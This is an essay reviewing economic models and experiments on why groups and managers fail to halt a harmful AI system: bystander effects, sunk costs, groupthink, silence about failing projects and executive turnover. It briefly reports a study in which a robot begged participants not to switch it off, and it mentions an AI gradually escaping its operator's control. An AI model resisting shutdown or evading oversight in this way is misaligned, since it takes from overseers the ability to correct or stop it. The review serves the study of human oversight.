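Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of motivation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and expertise. The range of work AI agents can do therefore grows faster than the range people can afford to verify. Competition pushes firms to deploy systems without verification, which becomes rational for each firm even as hidden problems accumulate.

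Two further effects reduce the number of people who could detect a fault. Firms automate the junior work through which new experts used to learn, and existing experts turn their knowledge into training data for systems that replace them. Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI does not solve the problem, because the two systems may share blind spots and so create false confidence.

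In their model, firms that deploy unverified systems pass much of the risk on to everyone else, so this is not mainly an agency problem. But part of the hidden harm could also fall on the operator. In that case, the manager who could stop the system may have no evidence that it should be stopped, even if nobody is concealing anything.

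## Models of groups in which several people could stop the system

The models so far assume that one manager decides whether to stop the system. In many organizations, several people could stop it, such as an engineer on call, the head of a safety team or a senior executive. Giving more people this power does not necessarily make a halt more likely, because a group can leave a harmful system running even when every member would gain from stopping it.

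### Waiting for someone else to act

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which one person's action is enough to benefit everyone. Suppose any of n people could halt a system. A halt is worth b to each of them, whoever calls it. Anyone who calls it also personally loses c, which is smaller than b. They all choose at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. In the notation of the shutdown rule, b is aH − gG and c is k.

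A member who acts receives b − c, while one who stays passive receives b if anyone else acts and nothing otherwise. Neither strategy is dominant, because acting is better if nobody else acts and worse if somebody does. The game has stable outcomes in which exactly one person acts, but each member would prefer that person to be someone else. If nothing distinguishes the members, the natural solution is for all of them to act with the same probability.

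Let r be the probability that a member stays passive. The other n − 1 members all stay passive with probability r^(n−1). A member will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

b − c = b(1 − r^(n−1))

Each member therefore stays passive with probability r = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the probability that nobody acts is r^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| People who could act | Each stays passive (c/b = 0.1) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.1) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.5) |
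|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **2** | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| **3** | 31.6% | 3.2% | 35.4% |
| **10** | 77.4% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| **100** | 97.7% | 9.8% | 49.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches c/b. Each member's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if they acted for certain, so nobody benefits from having colleagues who could act instead. Diekmann links the game to the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists had studied in bystander experiments.

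In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) shows that when people volunteer anonymously, the chance that nobody acts still rises with group size, even if only one of the volunteers is chosen to act.

In this game, a shutdown is more likely when everyone is exposed to the harm and when that harm is more serious, as the argument from self-interest predicts. If the value of a halt to each of ten people doubles, c/b falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the chance that nobody acts falls from 7.7% to 3.6%. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) proposes raising the damage from inaction as a practical solution to such dilemmas.

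The game leaves out many of the ways organizations solve this problem. Colleagues can talk and agree on who will act. An operator can assign the duty to one person, who will then act whenever b exceeds c. Rank can also show who should act, although it may give junior staff another reason to wait. *Let George Do It* points out that many large groups have overcome the temptation to leave work to others. The formula therefore describes a group without these arrangements, or one where they have failed.

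*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) explains that members who can see whether anyone has acted must decide how long to wait. Suppose a faulty system harms each member by 1 unit a week until someone halts it, and whoever halts it takes a loss of 8 units. One person alone would act immediately if the harm would otherwise last more than eight weeks. In a group, waiting a little longer is worthwhile only if a colleague might act first. If all members behave alike, waiting and acting are equally attractive to each member when the others act at a combined rate of one-eighth per week. Someone does eventually stop the system, after an average delay of four weeks in a group of two and just over seven in a group of ten.

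### When nobody has enough reason to look

In the volunteer's dilemma, the potential volunteers know that the system should stop. But finding this out may take work by many people, and each of them may do too little.

Suppose that ten engineers share their organization's gains and losses equally, and each can check one part of an AI system. Each check saves the organization 5 on average, but the engineer who does it personally loses 1 and receives only a tenth of the saving, 0.5, so nobody checks. If all ten checked, each would receive 5 and lose 1, a net gain of 4.

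Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that changing the shares can't solve this problem in general. In his model, people can observe the team's total output but not each member's effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets out the proof that no rule for dividing the whole output among the members can make all of them work as hard as would be best for the team.

In the example, the organization must cut an engineer's pay by at least 1 to deter them from skipping a check. It can't tell who skipped the check, so it has to cut everyone's pay by 1, or 10 in total. But the missed check reduced output by only 5, and a rule that always shares out the whole output can't cut total pay by more than the lost output. In Holmstrom's model, members can vary their effort by small amounts, and the problem always arises because the last bit of effort burdens a member by about as much as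 it adds to output.

These models can apply to vigilance as well as hard work. Holmstrom (2018) said in his Nobel lecture that "effort" in the standard model of a principal and one agent should not be taken literally. For people who could stop an AI system, it could mean reading logs, investigating a complaint or pressing a colleague for an answer.

A halt may also need different contributions from different people. If an engineer must find the fault and an executive must act on it, each contribution is worthless without the other, so each adds the full value of the halt. If the halt is worth 40, paying both people the full value of their contributions would take 80. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* explains the theorem this way.

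The solution is to stop sharing out the whole output. The principal could pay each engineer 2 if the total shows that all ten checks took place, and nothing otherwise. An engineer who skipped a check would then lose 2. Holmstrom concludes that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that distribute everything to their workers.

A group bonus that everyone loses if anyone skips a check is difficult to apply to a shutdown. An engineer who expects a colleague to skip a check has no reason to do their own, because everyone will lose the bonus anyway. If the bonus depends on reported faults, the group also has a common interest in hiding them. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) finds that a team of people who dislike risk can sometimes reach the best level of effort without an outside owner, using a contract that punishes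 all but one of them after a poor result. Few employers could impose such a contract.

### How many people must agree

People who all want the best for the organization may still disagree about whether the system needs to be stopped. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare ways to organize decision-makers who make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one decision-maker can approve it. If individual judgement is the same in both, a hierarchy rejects more good projects and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

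A halt can take the place of the project. Suppose that three reviewers each recognize a necessary halt with probability 0.6 and call for an unnecessary one with probability 0.1. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula for a group of n that acts when at least k members agree. If each agrees with probability p, the group acts with probability

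Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

| Rule | Necessary halts that happen | Unnecessary halts that happen |
|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer decides alone** | 60% | 10% |
| **All three must agree** | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| **Two of three must agree** | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| **Any one can stop the system** | 93.6% | 27.1% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose stopping the system is the right decision in one review out of twenty. Letting any one reviewer stop it is the best of the three group rules if missing a necessary halt does more than about 16 times as much harm as an unnecessary halt. Requiring all three reviewers to agree is best only if missing a necessary halt does less than about 1.2 times as much harm. Between these figures, requiring two of the three to agree is best.

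Much also depends on whether the reviewers must approve a halt or approve continued operation. Any one of the three can stop the system if all must approve continued operation, but any one can keep it running if all must approve a halt. An organization that requires unanimity both to launch a system and to withdraw it therefore moves from the bottom row of the table to the second row on launch day, perhaps without anyone intending it.

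The second row also describes a warning that must pass through three levels of management, each of which can reject it. Witnesses in General Motors' inquiry into its faulty ignition switches described proposed fixes that never got out of committee.

These calculations assume that the reviewers judge independently. If they all rely on the same test results and always reach the same conclusion, every rule gives the same results as a single reviewer, 60% and 10%. If they share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, letting any one stop the system catches 76.8% of necessary halts, and requiring all three catches 40.8%. Correlation therefore makes the choice of rule less important and extra reviewers less useful. Even with independent judgement, perfect reliability would be impractical. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses a theorem about building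 a completely reliable system from unreliable parts, and notes that the result requires infinitely many of them.

Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the decision rule. In the working-paper version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) show that decision-makers demand stronger evidence when any one of them can approve a project than when a second must confirm it. If the same were true of halts, the results of the two rules would differ less. If each reviewer who could stop the system alone became more cautious, recognizing 40% of necessary halts and raising false alarms 3% of the time, a group of three would catch 78.4% of necessary halts and stop the system in 8.7% of cases where no halt was needed.

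Fear of personal consequences adds to this caution. Suppose this fear means that reviewers who recognize a necessary halt speak up only half the time. Then 65.7% of necessary halts happen if any one of the three reviewers can stop the system, but only 2.7% happen if all three must agree. The personal consequences may also depend on the rule, because someone who stops a system alone is easier to blame than a member of a unanimous committee. Sah and Stiglitz mention the common criticism that collective decisions make it hard to reward or punish individual bureaucrats. That difficulty could protect people who agree to a halt as well as people who fail to call one.

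### When denial spreads

People may also persuade themselves that the system is safe. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models a group working on a joint project. Everyone receives the same news about its prospects. When the news is bad, each person either accepts it or puts it out of mind, then decides whether to keep working. Until the results arrive, people enjoy hope and suffer dread, so they have a reason to deny bad news even though denial leads to worse decisions. They know they have this tendency, so they don't fully trust their own optimism.

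Denial is more likely to spread through a group when it makes the outcome worse for other people. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. When colleagues who ignore bad news will do damage, accepting the news also means accepting that damage, so others have more reason to ignore it too. The news is easier to accept when those colleagues make the outcome better for everyone else, perhaps by working hard on a project that is still worthwhile.

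Suppose that there is a 90% chance of good news. If everyone keeps working, each person gains 10 after good news and loses 10 after bad news. One fifth of that result depends on the person's own work and four fifths on their colleagues' work. Working costs 1. While people wait for the results, each unit of expected gain or loss also produces 0.2 units of pleasure or dread. Ignoring the news has no cost of its own. After bad news, one person's payoffs are:

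| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the news** | 0 | −9.6 |
| **Deny it** | −1.0 | −9.4 |

If colleagues accept the news and stop working, each person does better by accepting it too. If colleagues deny it and keep working, someone who accepts it loses 8 through their work and suffers 1.6 of dread, a total loss of 9.6. Someone who joins the denial loses 1 by working and the full 10 from the outcome, but enjoys 1.6 of hope beforehand, which reduces the total loss to 9.4. Either shared acceptance or shared denial can therefore persist, even though everyone would be much better off if the whole group accepted the news.

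Bénabou derives a condition for there to be circumstances in which both patterns are possible:

(1 − q)(U + D) < (1 − α)D

Here, q is the probability of good news, U is the gain after good news, D is the loss after bad news, and α is the share of a person's result that depends on their own work. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 8. The condition requires the damage from colleagues' denial to be large compared with the ordinary temptation to believe good news. Whether a group can then slip into denial also depends on how strongly its members feel hope and dread.

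The model complicates the argument that an operator will stop a system because the harm falls on the operator. People whose results depend more on one another are more likely to fall into denial together. In the example, colleagues' work must determine at least about 78% of each person's result for denial to sustain itself. Bénabou shows that some people who would never deceive themselves when working alone would always do so in a group. He expects collective denial to be most likely where new and complex technologies combine a probable profit with a small chance of disaster and people have few ways to leave. A developer of powerful AI whose employees own its shares could fit this description.

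Although a shared fate favours denial, more severe harm to the operator often favours acceptance. If the loss after bad news doubles to 20, a person whose colleagues deny the news gets −19.2 by accepting it and −19.6 by denying it, so collective denial breaks down. Bénabou also describes an opposing effect, in which worse news makes colleagues' denial more frightening and so pushes people to deny the news too. Under the model's formulas and its assumption that the project looks worthwhile before any news arrives, this effect can prevail only if denial is itself substantially burdensome, for example because destroying evidence takes effort.

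The result also depends on nobody being able to stop the whole project. Each person in the model controls only their own work, so accepting the news does not protect them from what their colleagues do. Someone who could switch off the whole system without any loss to themselves would get a payoff of 0 by accepting the news, and would have no reason to deny it. Shared exposure to harm is therefore most likely to strengthen denial where a halt needs many people's agreement. Individual errors of judgement also block necessary halts most often in those groups.

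Bénabou shows that when subordinates suffer greatly from a leader's mistakes but the leader suffers little from theirs, subordinates tend to follow the leader into realism or denial and have little influence in return. An engineer who accepts the evidence of harm may therefore fail to change an executive's mind, even if the executive would lose heavily from a disaster. People would benefit from agreeing in advance to protect dissenters, but once bad news arrives they may all prefer not to listen.

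Bénabou cites evidence from finance that people with much to lose can remain optimistic. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any point. Mid-level managers in mortgage securitization were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts in other fields to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell. These people risked their own money, so a conflict of interest alone doesn't explain their behavior. However, the evidence doesn't show that they got their optimism from colleagues, since optimists may have been more likely to choose those jobs.

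## Laboratory experiments on sunk costs, bad news and inaction in groups

Experimenters assign participants to situations at random instead of letting them choose. If one group has already spent money on a project, another has not, and nothing else differs, the spending explains any difference in what they do next. But most participants are students who stand to lose little or nothing, so their choices are better evidence that a cause exists than of how strong it is inside a firm.

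### Responsibility for a failing choice

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. In it, 240 business students each played a financial executive. Half chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

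Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million. Among students who saw bad results, responsibility raised the new investment by about $3.6 million, or 18% of the budget. A manager who launched a harmful AI system is in a similar position, although a declining division might really need more research money, whereas leaving a harmful system on allows it to do more harm.

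Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021, *Economics and Business Review*) gave a Polish translation of the task to 425 people and analysed the answers of 365, excluding those who finished implausibly fast or slowly. Participants gave somewhat more to successful divisions than to failing ones. Having made the original choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave, even after bad results.

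The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, so chance does not easily explain the missing effect. But Staw's responsible participants had to justify their choice briefly in writing, and Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it might have affected what people remembered. If defending a decision is what commits people to it, dropping the step would weaken the effect. An executive who launched an AI system has usually defended it many times.

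*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's result. FORRT, an open-research network that tracks replications, lists the result of another attempt, from 2022, as mixed. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) tested the same question using the standard protocols of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment themselves. Responsibility therefore seems to matter under some conditions, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict which ones.

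One reason may be that responsibility matters only indirectly, through people's preferences. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had chosen an option liked it more than people who hadn't. Participants who preferred the same option without having chosen it reinvested about as much, and persisted about as long, as those who had chosen it. If this holds in organizations, handing the shutdown decision to a new manager will help only when that manager likes the system less than their predecessor did.

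People also do not necessarily avoid looking at the evidence. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in how decision-makers searched for information after their first choice had turned out badly, contrary to a widely cited earlier result. People may still misjudge what they find, and even a manager who reads every incident report can become more committed to a failing system.

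McCain (1986) found that 100 business students making repeated investment decisions escalated at first and then withdrew. They escalated less when other investments were available. This suggests that an operator is most likely to keep a failing AI system running after its first bad results, and that a working substitute makes the system easier to give up.

### Money already spent

Staw's task concerns who made the earlier decision. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether the spending itself matters. They told one group of students that an airline company had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar, and that a competitor had begun selling a faster and more economical plane when the project was 90% complete. These students decided whether the company should spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish its plane. Other students read about the same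 competitor but decided whether to spend $1 million on a new project.

| | Project 90% complete | Nothing spent yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Student plays the company's president** | 41 of 48 would invest (85%) | 10 of 60 would invest (17%) |
| **Student judges another company** | 37 of 58 would invest (64%) | 2 of 37 would invest (5%) |

Playing the president made students more willing to invest in both cases. The gap between the columns was 69 percentage points for presidents and 58 for outside judges, so most of the effect did not depend on personal involvement. An outside reviewer may therefore be nearly as reluctant as the project's head to abandon an expensive AI system.

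The two columns differ in more than the money already spent. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it buys a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and raised the price of the new project to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students would invest. But those students had to spend ten times as much as students who only had to finish the plane. No version holds both the remaining expense and the quality of the plane constant. People may also value completing a nearly finished project for its own sake.

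Their simpler tests avoid these problems and show smaller effects. At a university theatre, they randomly assigned season ticket buyers to pay full price or get one of two discounts. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with either discount used 3.3. The effect lasted about six months, and there was no significant difference over the last five plays.

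Students who had paid for both a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip had to choose one. About a third chose the $100 trip, even though they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. The proportion was almost the same among students whose economics course had covered sunk costs that semester.

Money already spent can also distort the forecast behind a shutdown decision. Students with the nearly finished plane put its chance of financial success at 41%, while students who had spent nothing put it at 34%. A higher estimate raises G, the expected gain from continuing, in the shutdown rule. The difference is modest, and Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led students to invest or the decision to invest made them optimistic.

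The sunk cost effect often shrinks when people face real incentives. In *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island and could pay to move to another. Someone prone to the fallacy would dig longer on an island that had been expensive to reach. The researchers varied eleven features of the game, including the size of the sunk cost and how players learned an island's value. They found a "surprisingly small" effect, and the psychological factors they tested made little difference.

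In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found no standard sunk-cost bias when participants decided whether to add a second investment to a first. According to Białek and colleagues, the same people who showed the usual bias in hypothetical stories showed the reverse when they actually invested. This makes it hard to predict an executive's behaviour from questionnaires.

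But the effect doesn't always vanish. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let people earn a lottery ticket by working, then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one for free. 23% of them kept the worse ticket. The endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once one owns them, accounted for only about a third of this.

The kind of investment may matter too. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated earlier experiments and largely confirmed the findings for money, but the findings for time were less stable. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a similar dispute about whether past mental effort produces a sunk cost effect. In a preprint, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants persisted more after a partner had put in effort and when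 they believed the partner could see their decision. The second result fits the reputational models better than it fits a simple dislike of waste.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, 2012) is the broadest summary of this research. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. It sorts the possible causes of escalation into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organization. Sunk costs, personal responsibility and closeness to completion were among the factors associated with more escalation, while information about better uses for the money was associated with less. The meta-analysis predates the failed replication of Staw and the more recent tests with real incentives, so its average effects may be too high.

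Agency problems were also associated with more escalation in the meta-analysis. Harrell and Harrison tested this link directly in a 1994 experiment in which participants managed a project that had become unprofitable for the company. Consistent with the reputational models, participants were most likely to continue the project when they had both private information about its prospects and a personal incentive to continue.

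### Keeping quiet about a failing project

A manager can't act on a fault that nobody reports. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Depledge had participants play someone who knew that a software project was in serious trouble and say whether they would report it. The researchers varied how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone on the project had behaved improperly. Participants were more willing to report the trouble when the potential harm was greater and when someone had behaved improperly.

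The experiment builds on a model of whistleblowing in which people report a matter only if they decide that it ought to be reported, that reporting it is their own responsibility, and that they are willing to do so. Greater harm makes the need for a report clearer, which supports the argument from self-interest. But an AI system can be dangerous without anyone having done wrong, and people who see no wrongdoing may not think they ought to report a technical doubt.

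One reason people are unwilling to report bad news is that they fear blame. In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (2008), Park, Im and Keil varied who was at fault for a project's problems. Participants were more willing to report bad news when an outside vendor was responsible than when the fault lay inside their own organization. The news was otherwise the same, so the difference reflects what the reporter had to fear from it. An engineer might therefore report a fault in a purchased AI model more readily than the same fault in a model their own team had trained.

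The effect of doubting that anyone will listen is harder to isolate. Park and Keil (2009), in *Organizational Silence and Whistle-Blowing on IT Projects*, found that an organization's policies and its managers' habits could create a "climate of silence" that made participants less willing to report. But the idea of such a climate combines the belief that speaking up is dangerous with the belief that it is useless, so an experiment that changes both cannot show which one keeps people quiet.

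Suppose a halt is worth 4 to an engineer, reporting the fault causes trouble with colleagues that the engineer weighs at 1, and a report has a 10% chance of leading to a halt. The expected benefit of reporting is 0.4, which is less than the harm, so the engineer stays silent. Raising the chance that managers act to 30% would increase the expected benefit to 1.2 and make reporting worthwhile without any new protection. Protection that halved the harm to 0.5 would not be enough at a 10% chance, but it would be at 20%, where the expected benefit is 0.8.

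Managers sometimes ignore warnings, which Keil and his co-authors call the deaf effect. In an experiment reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006), decision-makers were more likely to continue a troubled project when the person who brought the bad news lacked credibility. *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) found that decision-makers were also more likely to heed a messenger they saw as a partner than one they saw as an opponent. An employee who expects to be ignored may therefore be right, especially if managers regard the safety team as an obstacle. It is reasonable, up to a point, to discount a source with little credibility, so ignoring a warning is not always a failure.

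Most of these experiments asked people what they would do in an imagined job, and people are poor judges of whether they would speak up. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange showed this in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter asked 149 students to write a statement urging friends to join a plainly unethical study, and gave them a way to report it to an ethics committee. About 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported it. Of 138 other students who were only told about the situation, 65% predicted that they would report it and fewer than 4% that they would comply. The experiments on software projects therefore probably overstate how often people would report problems, though they can still show what makes reporting more or less likely.

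### When others could act

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) tested whether people hold back when others could act instead. New York University students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. They then heard a recording that sounded like another student having a severe seizure. Some participants believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more students were listening.

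| Bystanders, including the participant | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help within six minutes | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| **2** | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| **5** | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

Believing that others could help was enough to cause the large drop from 85% to 31%. Participants could not have been copying each other, because they neither saw nor heard how anyone else reacted. Many of those who did nothing were visibly upset when the experimenter came in, so their inaction was not due to indifference.

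If real bystanders had acted independently at the rates in the table, though, the victim would have had about an 85% chance in all three cases that at least one of them sought help before the seizure ended. On these figures, an operator that gives five engineers the power to halt a system might be as safe as one that gives it to a single engineer, but no safer.

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley found that groups do worse when people can see each other. This experiment is closer to the case of an operator harmed by its own system, because the danger appeared to threaten the participants. Smoke came into a room through a vent while students filled in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. If each had acted independently and been as likely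 to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups. Only 10% of students reported the smoke when they sat with two people who had been told to ignore it.

Many who stayed in the room decided that the smoke was harmless. They took each other's calm as evidence that there was no danger, even though they had a personal stake in the outcome. Staff watching an AI system behave oddly could reassure each other in the same way, especially if the first people to notice carry on working.

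*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 105 effects from four decades of research with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by about 0.35 standard deviations. If a person alone would act 60% of the time, an effect of that size would lower the rate to about 44%. If five people each acted independently at that lower rate, at least one would act 94% of the time. With an average bystander effect, a group is therefore still more likely to act than an individual, unless its members also influence one another as they did in the smoke-filled room.

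The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, and in some of them it disappeared or reversed. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognize dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and find it more distressing to do nothing. Other bystanders can also provide physical support, such as against an attacker. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders were not strangers.

This is encouraging for severe AI harm, but severity seems to help mainly when people can recognize it, and the dangers in these experiments were mostly immediate and easy to see. An AI system that is visibly destroying its operator's records might prompt colleagues to act quickly, while one that is gradually escaping its operator's control could be far more dangerous and still look like the harmless smoke. Colleagues also don't make it physically safer to stop a system, though they can share the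 blame.

### Deciding whether to stop a machine

Experiments with machines suggest further reasons for hesitation. In a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues (*Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot Off?*), participants worked with a small humanoid robot, and the experimenter then told them they could turn it off. For some of them, the robot was programmed to beg them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left it on, and the others took longer to switch it off than people who had heard no plea. Nobody gained anything by leaving it running. Switching it off caused participants only a little discomfort, but they also had little reason to do it, because the robot was doing no harm.

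In *Attribution of Intentional Agency Towards Robots Reduces One's Own Sense of Agency* (2020), Ciardo and colleagues tested a situation closer to a shutdown under pressure. Participants watched a balloon inflate on a screen and could give up points to stop it before it burst. In rounds where a robot could also stop it, participants felt less control over the result, even when they had stopped the balloon themselves. The effect did not appear when a simple air pump replaced the robot. This suggests that people can share responsibility with a machine much as they do with a colleague, although the finding is about how participants felt rather than a failure to act. An operator that uses one AI system to monitor another might weaken its staff's sense that the shutdown decision is theirs.

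Sharing responsibility with AI can also change what people do. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a general goal for an AI system, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, fewer than a fifth remained honest. Similarly, a manager who tells an AI system to maximize revenue may feel less responsible for resulting harm than one who ordered the harmful act, and so feel less need to step in, although the experiments did not test whether delegation makes people less inclined to intervene.

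People can also give up on an algorithm too soon. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants tie their pay to either an algorithm's forecasts or human forecasts. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecaster. An organization may therefore withdraw a useful system after seeing its errors, yet keep running a harmful one that makes few visible errors.

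### From participants to professionals

Professionals don't always behave as students do, but the available comparisons don't suggest that experience removes these problems. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that past mistakes affected later escalation, and that having persisted with a failing project had a different effect from having abandoned a promising one. A manager deciding whether to switch off an AI system may therefore be influenced by the memory of cancelling a good one, an experience that students lack.

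Dunegan studied a functioning organization and found that, under some conditions, people escalated less when someone else had made the original decision. Earlier work had also recommended reducing the risk of project failure, but this did not reduce escalation in that organization. Davis and Bobko (1986) found that escalation in public-sector decisions depended on how the choice was framed, so the wording of a briefing might influence ministers as well as experimental participants.

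Career consequences are the hardest part of a shutdown decision to reproduce in a laboratory. A participant who abandons an imaginary plane doesn't lose a promotion and faces only brief disapproval from the experimenter, so k in the shutdown rule is close to zero. A weak sunk-cost effect in the laboratory is therefore compatible with strong resistance in a firm where stopping ends a career. Real stakes can also weaken that resistance, because managers who will lose their own money if the system fails have a reason to think harder than someone answering a questionnaire, as the tests with real incentives suggest.

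The experiments also lack hierarchy and long time spans. Darley and Latané's participants were equals with no superior to consult, and they had six minutes to respond. Staff at an AI operator might have months to notice a fault, discuss it and agree who will act, which should make a halt more likely. But during those months a superior can tell them to wait, the team can spend more money, and the people who approved the launch can defend it in public.

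## Company records and surveys of managers

Company records show what managers did when their own jobs and reputations were at stake. Because companies do not choose their chief executives at random, researchers look for changes that have little to do with how well a company is doing, such as a retirement at a fixed age or a new state law. These studies deal with bad loans, unprofitable acquisitions, old factories and experimental drugs, and none concerns the shutdown of an AI system.

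### New decision-makers

A bank that expects a borrower to default sets money aside as a provision, and writes the loan off when it gives up on being repaid. Both steps amount to admitting that the loan was a mistake. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted more provisions for losses and more write-offs of bad loans.

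Provisions and write-offs did not predict executive turnover. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that boards dismissed executives once the losses were in the accounts. But a board may hear about bad loans before the accounts show them, replace those responsible and tell their successors to clean up the loans. The study's main weakness is that it can't rule this out, because the banks chose when to replace their executives.

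Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, came closer to separating the two explanations. He examined when companies sold recently acquired divisions. When the chief executive changed, a company became more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the previous chief executive had resigned or had apparently retired at 65.

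The successor to a chief executive who retires on schedule is less likely to have been hired to fix past mistakes, so not having made the earlier decision may be enough to explain the sales. However, some retirements are really dismissals. A chief executive close to retirement might also leave an embarrassing sale to the next person because they have little time left in the job, rather than because they are attached to the acquisition. Weisbach concludes only that his results fit several theories of agency problems.

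The pattern extends beyond failed acquisitions. In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach found that companies disinvest early in a chief executive's tenure and invest more later. The investment rate is about 6 to 8 percentage points lower in the first three years than in the rest of the tenure. This happens whether the previous chief executive was dismissed or left for reasons unrelated to performance, and regardless of the new one's earlier relationship with the company, so a mandate to clean up can't easily explain all of these cases. The later growth also suggests that new chief executives don't remain unusually willing to stop things. They may be more willing to stop what someone else started than what they started themselves.

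The most direct evidence on attachment to an earlier decision comes from a study of mergers by Marius Guenzel. In some mergers, the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares for each share of the company it is buying. Suppose the buyer promises one share, worth $50 at the time, and a general rise in the stock market lifts its price to $55 before the deal closes. The acquisition then costs 10% more, although the managers' decision has not changed.

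Guenzel compared deals in which such movements had raised the price with deals in which they had not. Companies later sold the acquired business at an 8–9% lower rate when the price change was at the upper quartile than when it was at the lower quartile. The effect appeared mainly in years when the chief executive who made the acquisition was still in office.

These managers were making real decisions about whole businesses, so the sunk cost effect can persist when the stakes are high. But the effect here is much smaller than the gap in the story about the nearly finished plane. Guenzel attributes it to the chief executive's own reluctance to waste what the company paid. Reputation may also play a part, because a higher purchase price makes a later sale look worse. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the market's rise did not make the acquired business more worth keeping.

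A successor's willingness to stop isn't always good for the organization. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, studied 79 changes of chief executive at Indian state-owned banks. The government set a common retirement age of 60 during the period, so the timing of a departure did not depend on the bank's results. For each change, they compared the bank with state-owned banks that kept their chief executive in the same quarter.

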